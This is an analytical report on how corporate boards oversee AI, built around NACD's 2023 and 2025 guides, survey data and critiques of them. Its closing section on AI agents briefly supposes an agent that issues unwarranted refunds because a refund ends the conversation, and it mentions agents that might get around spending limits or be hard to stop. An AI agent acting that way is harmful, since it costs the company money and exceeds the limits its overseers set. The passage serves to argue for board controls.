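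None of them opposes recruiting people who know AI. Ludwig prefers a few such directors and education for everyone, including visits to the parts of the company that already use AI well. Recent disclosures suggest why the warning matters. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, but that only 5% of all S&P 500 directors had such experience. If boards have about eleven members on average, the companies citing AI experience have an average of one or two such directors each, and the other directors could easily start deferring to them.

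Keeping all AI oversight with the full board keeps directors from deferring to a committee, and it suits a small board or a company whose whole business model is at stake. But it takes up agenda time. A full board is unlikely to go through vendor contracts or the results of a bias audit, so a committee will usually have to do the detailed work.

### Where large companies place AI oversight

The largest companies more often assign AI oversight to a committee than to the full board. In *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Wenger (2026) examined the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements, which companies send shareholders before the annual meeting. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. She found that 54% of the companies disclosed board oversight of AI. Of those, 63% named a committee, most often audit or technology, and 37% named the full board.

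Cybersecurity Dive reported that, in EY's 2025 review of Fortune 100 companies, four in ten had made at least one committee responsible for AI, up from one in ten a year earlier. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 21% of the companies in that review named the audit committee.

Dedicated technology committees have spread much more slowly. Henderson and Smith found that 17% of S&P 500 boards had one in 2026, up from 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead widened the work of an existing committee, usually audit. The technology committees don't necessarily all oversee AI, and some existed long before ChatGPT.

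The arrangements behind these percentages vary a great deal. Wenger describes three:

- Meta gives oversight to its privacy and product compliance committee.
- Citigroup's technology committee reviews AI trends and management's policies on generative AI.
- Lockheed Martin's full board keeps primary oversight, while the audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, a second committee at AI in classified programs, and the governance committee at a goal for training developers in AI ethics.

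Lockheed Martin comes closest to NACD's division of work. Wenger notes that the company faced no shareholder proposals about AI in 2025, while Meta faced several, and she suggests that Lockheed Martin's fuller disclosure may have helped. But Meta's social networks would attract such proposals under almost any committee structure, so the comparison is poor evidence that one structure is better than another.

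Smaller companies disclose far less. ISS, another firm that advises investors on voting, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI, using data from January 2026. Some of the rest may oversee AI without mentioning it. A company can also name a committee in its proxy statement before that committee has spent any time on AI, and investors can't tell from the name alone how often the committee discusses AI or what it asks.

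## How the guides were received and whether boards follow them

The Society for Corporate Governance, a membership body for corporate secretaries and other governance staff, recommended the 2025 guide five weeks after its publication. In a post for the Society's readers, *Board AI Oversight Framework*, Morrison (2025) called the four-pillar framework "instructive for companies of all types and sizes", however experienced they were with AI. Most of the post lists the guide's recommendations, and Morrison praises the flags and indicators as easy to put into practice. Morrison doesn't describe any board that has used the framework or look for weaknesses in it, so the post is more a recommendation to read the guide than an assessment of it.

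Steven Vaile, who advises boards on technology, is more critical. In *What the NACD AI Governance Framework Gets Right*, he agrees with NACD that boards can't leave AI governance entirely to management, that they should fill gaps in their own knowledge, and that ordinary IT oversight misses risks that AI brings. But he calls guidance written for every company "accurate and insufficient" for a mid-sized one, which he puts at £15 million to £80 million. Such a company has no chief AI officer and probably can't staff an AI committee, and its departments may be buying AI tools on credit cards without the board's knowledge.

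Vaile has a commercial interest in arguing that NACD's guidance is a good start that leaves work to do. His article ends by promoting his own Board AI Governance Framework and inviting boards to hire him. He also doesn't specify which NACD publication he means. His charge that NACD leaves the structure of oversight open is too strong for the 2025 guide, which sets out each committee's duties, suggests how often management should report, and warns about shadow AI. But his point about company size is reasonable. Sandlin and colleagues include among their green flags a data governance committee with members from every business unit, which a firm of 200 people is unlikely to have. He is also right that their advice leaves out the European Union's AI Act, which matters to a company that uses AI in Europe for hiring or another purpose the Act treats as high-risk.

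His alternative is short enough for a small board to use. Executives answer three questions in writing: which AI systems the company runs, which of them make or materially influence decisions about customers, employees or partners, and what oversight each of those has. The board then looks for systems whose oversight depends on one person's attention and has no documented process. This is close to the inventory in the 2025 guide, narrowed to the systems that can do the most harm.

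There appears to be little other public criticism of the guides, and no prominent assessment by academics or investors. This is weak evidence of agreement, because few people outside boardrooms have a reason to critique a short guide for directors. Some of the favorable coverage comes from sources with ties to NACD. For example, an article on the website of Stinson, a law firm that sponsors NACD's Heartland chapter, quotes the 2023 guide and then presents best practices from one of the firm's partners.

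Other advisers also use NACD's surveys without necessarily endorsing the guides. The *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, which the nonprofit EqualAI produced with the law firm WilmerHale in January 2026, uses NACD's survey figures to argue that boards need better AI governance and recommends NACD's list of six AI competencies for directors. It doesn't discuss either guide, so it doesn't show what EqualAI or WilmerHale thinks of the four pillars.

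### What directors say their boards do

In the 2023 guide, NACD reported that 95% of directors expected AI to affect their business within a year, but only 28% said it was a regular feature of board conversations. NACD asked about AI again in a spring 2025 survey. *Public Company Directors Speak!* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 201 public company directors took part and 146 answered the question about AI oversight.

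The table below combines their answers, from NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), with those of 65 respondents to NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What the board has done | Public companies (146) | Private companies (65) | Both (211) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for full-board discussion of AI | 62% | 62% | 62% |
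| Assessed AI risks | 49% | 43% | 47% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Put AI oversight in committee charters | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Set up an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 14% | 17% |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 9% | 17% | 11% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% | 15% | 9% |

In the 2025 guide, Sandlin and colleagues give slightly different figures from NACD's public company table: just under 25% for charters, 21% for audits and just over 11% for budgets. They attribute these to the public company survey, with 211 respondents. But 211 is the total for both surveys (146 plus 65), and the guide's percentages match the combined answers in the last column. NACD almost certainly pooled the two surveys and labeled the result as the public company survey. The error is small,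 but the first column is the better comparison for public company directors.

The guide also overstates one result. Sandlin and colleagues write that only 23% of boards have assessed how AI might disrupt their company's strategy. The matching survey item is "reevaluated corporate strategy to incorporate AI impact", which 49 of the 211 respondents selected. A board could assess the threat, decide that its strategy was sound, and not select that item.

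Most boards were discussing AI by spring 2025, but few had built the arrangements that NACD recommends. NACD drew the same conclusion in its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), where its analysis is headed "Board Focus Improves While Governance Practices Lag".

Some of the low figures probably understate what boards are doing. Sandlin and colleagues recommend including AI in the ordinary annual budget, and a director whose board does that might not say it had approved a budget for AI projects. Management may also have made an inventory of AI tools even if the board has not conducted an audit.

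The 6% for metrics is harder to excuse. Many more boards surely receive some numbers about AI, but if management chose those numbers, the board has the "circular governance" that the 2025 guide warns against. But the 6% represents only nine people, and the higher private company figure represents ten, so the gap between public and private boards on metrics could easily be chance.

### What other surveys add

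Deloitte's 2025 survey of directors and executives helps show how often boards discuss AI. *Governance of AI*, by Marks, Abrash and Probst, reports that 31% of respondents said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. The other 69%, whose boards discussed it at least occasionally, is close to NACD's 62%. But only 17% said AI came up at every meeting, and 19% said it came up once a year. According to EqualAI, 33% of Deloitte's respondents said it came up twice a year. Many of the boards in NACD's 62% may therefore have discussed AI only once or twice a year.

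The Deloitte results also show how much the wording of a question matters. About half of respondents said their organizations provided basic AI education to the board, while 18% in NACD's survey had an education plan. The two surveys reached different people, but inviting a speaker is also easier than adopting a plan. Two-thirds of Deloitte's respondents still said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79%.

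In 2026, boards still received weak information about AI. In the survey PwC published that September, directors' most common AI worry was cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, which 69% put among their top three. Large investments without clear returns came next at 44%, and 35% worried that people would rely too much on AI's output. Yet only 25% of directors rated the information they received on AI investments and returns as good or excellent, and only 18% said the same of metrics linking AI's results, risks and business performance. Many boards thus seem to lack the reports they need to follow up on their concerns.

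The same survey suggests that many boards don't follow the 2025 guide's advice to plan for AI expertise when directors leave. Just over half of directors thought their board should replace at least one member, and only 36% of those directors said the board was considering skill gaps in its succession planning. The question covered all skills, so the share planning specifically for AI is presumably no higher.

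For its *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), NACD surveyed 192 people, 92% of them independent directors, about strategy execution, risk and human capital. The public summaries of the human capital and risk results don't update the 2025 figures for charters, audits, budgets or metrics. One finding relevant to the guides is that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI, other emerging technologies and the resulting workforce changes would affect their talent strategy.

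In 2025, 53% of public company respondents said their boards had asked management about AI and future workforce needs. A board can ask about this at one meeting without ever reviewing the talent strategy, so the figure doesn't mean boards have gone backwards. Deloitte Insights' *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI* suggests that one reason the review might not happen is that boards often oversee the workforce and technology separately. On risk, NACD found that directors wanted reports to cover emerging trends in more depth, and that boards lacked some of the information they needed to judge their companies' resilience.

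### Why the surveys can't show that the guides worked

Morrison and EqualAI both repeat the most quoted comparison, a rise from 28% in 2023 to 62% in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure is the share of directors who said AI was a regular feature of board conversations, and the 2025 figure is the share whose boards had set aside agenda time for it. A board that held a single session on AI would count in 2025 but probably not in 2023.

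The private company results suggest that the change in question wording affected the reported growth. Between the same two years, NACD reports that board discussion of AI rose 39 percentage points, from 23% to 62%, but the question changed. The share asking management about AI's effect on workforce needs, apparently a more consistent question, rose 15 points, from 47% to 62%. The two questions cover different activities and the private sample is small, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to wording. Still, board attention to AI probably grew by less than the headline comparison implies.

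NACD (2025) described the respondents to its 2025 public company survey as its own members. People who join a governance association and answer its survey are probably more interested in governance than the average director. They also hear NACD's advice regularly and know which answers reflect well on a board. Both effects would tend to make the figures too high for US boards in general. Even a random sample of 146 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the 27% for charters.

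The 2025 guide could not have affected the 2025 survey, because NACD ran the survey in the spring and published the guide in September. The 2023 guide came out earlier and may have influenced the results, but companies were adopting generative AI rapidly in those two years, and any board would have had reasons to discuss it without reading anything from NACD. To find out whether a guide changes what boards do, researchers would need to follow the same boards over time and compare those that used it with similar boards that didn't. NACD's surveys were not designed for that. They are better evidence of where boards are weak, because the boards that reported the low figures probably do more than most.

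### NACD's knowledge and its interests

NACD is well placed to write for directors because its annual member surveys give it a good idea of what they find difficult. Some of the 2025 guide's most useful material is about engaging directors without a technical background. In one example, a company simulated a crisis over an AI discrimination lawsuit, and its directors had to decide how to respond. The exercise exposed gaps in the board's procedures that a lecture on machine learning would probably not have revealed.

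NACD also sells AI education to directors through *AI Governance Education*, which offers courses, certificates, workshops, online learning and advisory sessions in their own boardrooms. The 2025 guide's advice on director education and AI credentials could increase demand for these services, although its recommendations don't direct readers to them.

NACD's partners also have products to sell. According to *KUNGFU.AI Partners with NACD to Equip Boards for the Age of AI*, the AI company KUNGFU.AI trained NACD members, co-hosted a webinar that more than 400 directors attended, and co-wrote a report on adapting governance to AI. NACD also published *The Board's Playbook for Navigating AI Policy* (Turgal, 2025) and clearly labelled it as partner content from Optiv Security, so readers can allow for the source.

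None of this makes the advice wrong. Directors say they lack AI knowledge in PwC's and Deloitte's surveys as well as NACD's, although PwC and Deloitte also sell advice to companies. Skepticism is most warranted where following the advice costs money and benefits the adviser. NACD gets no obvious revenue when a board inventories AI tools or clarifies a charter, but it does earn money from a credential. Before paying for one, a board should ask whether directors could learn as much from the company's own staff training and from using the tools themselves. A subtler risk is that an organization that earns money from AI education has little reason to tell a board that AI hardly matters to its company.

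### AI agents

The 2025 guide appeared as companies were starting to use AI agents, systems that use other software to pursue a goal through several steps. An agent can issue a refund or change a customer's record, while an ordinary chatbot would only draft a reply for an employee to approve. The guide's recommendations, flags and indicators don't mention agents, though one green flag describes something close to one, an AI system that identifies customers who may leave and "automatically triggers" campaigns to keep them. Sandlin and colleagues present this as good process redesign and don't discuss what limits the system should have.

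Agentic AI was already being discussed at the time. Marks and colleagues had used it as an example of a development that boards should follow, and by August 2026 PwC's board guide had a chapter on companies whose workforce includes both people and agents.

An AI agent can do harm that nobody intended. For instance, an agent told to settle complaints quickly might refund customers who aren't entitled to the money, because a refund ends the conversation. PwC warns that AI systems can behave unpredictably or deteriorate over time, and wants management to monitor them continuously.

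Directors already oversee controls on employees, such as spending limits, restricted access and the rule that nobody approves their own payments. Similar controls make sense for an AI agent, but they may not be enough. An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks, and a company can't rely on the threat of dismissal to reduce its mistakes.

Much of the 2025 guide also applies to AI agents. Its map of AI tools and the data they can access is a good starting point. Sandlin and colleagues also call for named leaders, a process for escalating decisions, and reports more often than once a quarter. Their warning about circular governance matters more with agents, because the team that deployed an agent may be the only one that sees its mistakes. A board could also adapt the lawsuit simulation to rehearse an incident in which an agent has acted wrongly and nobody is sure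 how to stop it.

The gaps mostly concern what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose a retailer gives an agent access to its customer database and its refund system. The 2025 map would show the data the agent can read and the controls on it, but nothing in the guide prompts management to list the actions the agent can take. The board would also want to know how large a refund the agent can make without approval, who can shut it off on a weekend, and whether the company keeps a record of each action. Directors need to know that someone has set a refund limit and tested whether the agent can get around it, but they don't need to set the limit themselves.

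PwC's guide covers more of this. It recommends that management decide when a person must approve, review or override an agent's work. It includes a system's ability to act by itself among the criteria for stricter review. PwC also suggests that internal audit or an outside firm may need to check the riskiest systems. The guide calls for clear triggers for telling the board about a serious incident, and suggests the number of significant incidents escalated to senior leaders as a possible metric. PwC sells consulting on AI, and it had almost a year longer than NACD to watch companies adopt agents. A board that already uses the four pillars could add these points to its risk pillar.

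Of these practices, only scheduled reporting is plainly inadequate by itself for overseeing AI agents. Even a report every two weeks, the shortest interval Sandlin and colleagues suggest, is too slow if an agent is sending money to the wrong people. Management has to be able to stop the agent immediately, and the board should agree in advance which incidents it wants to hear about the same day.
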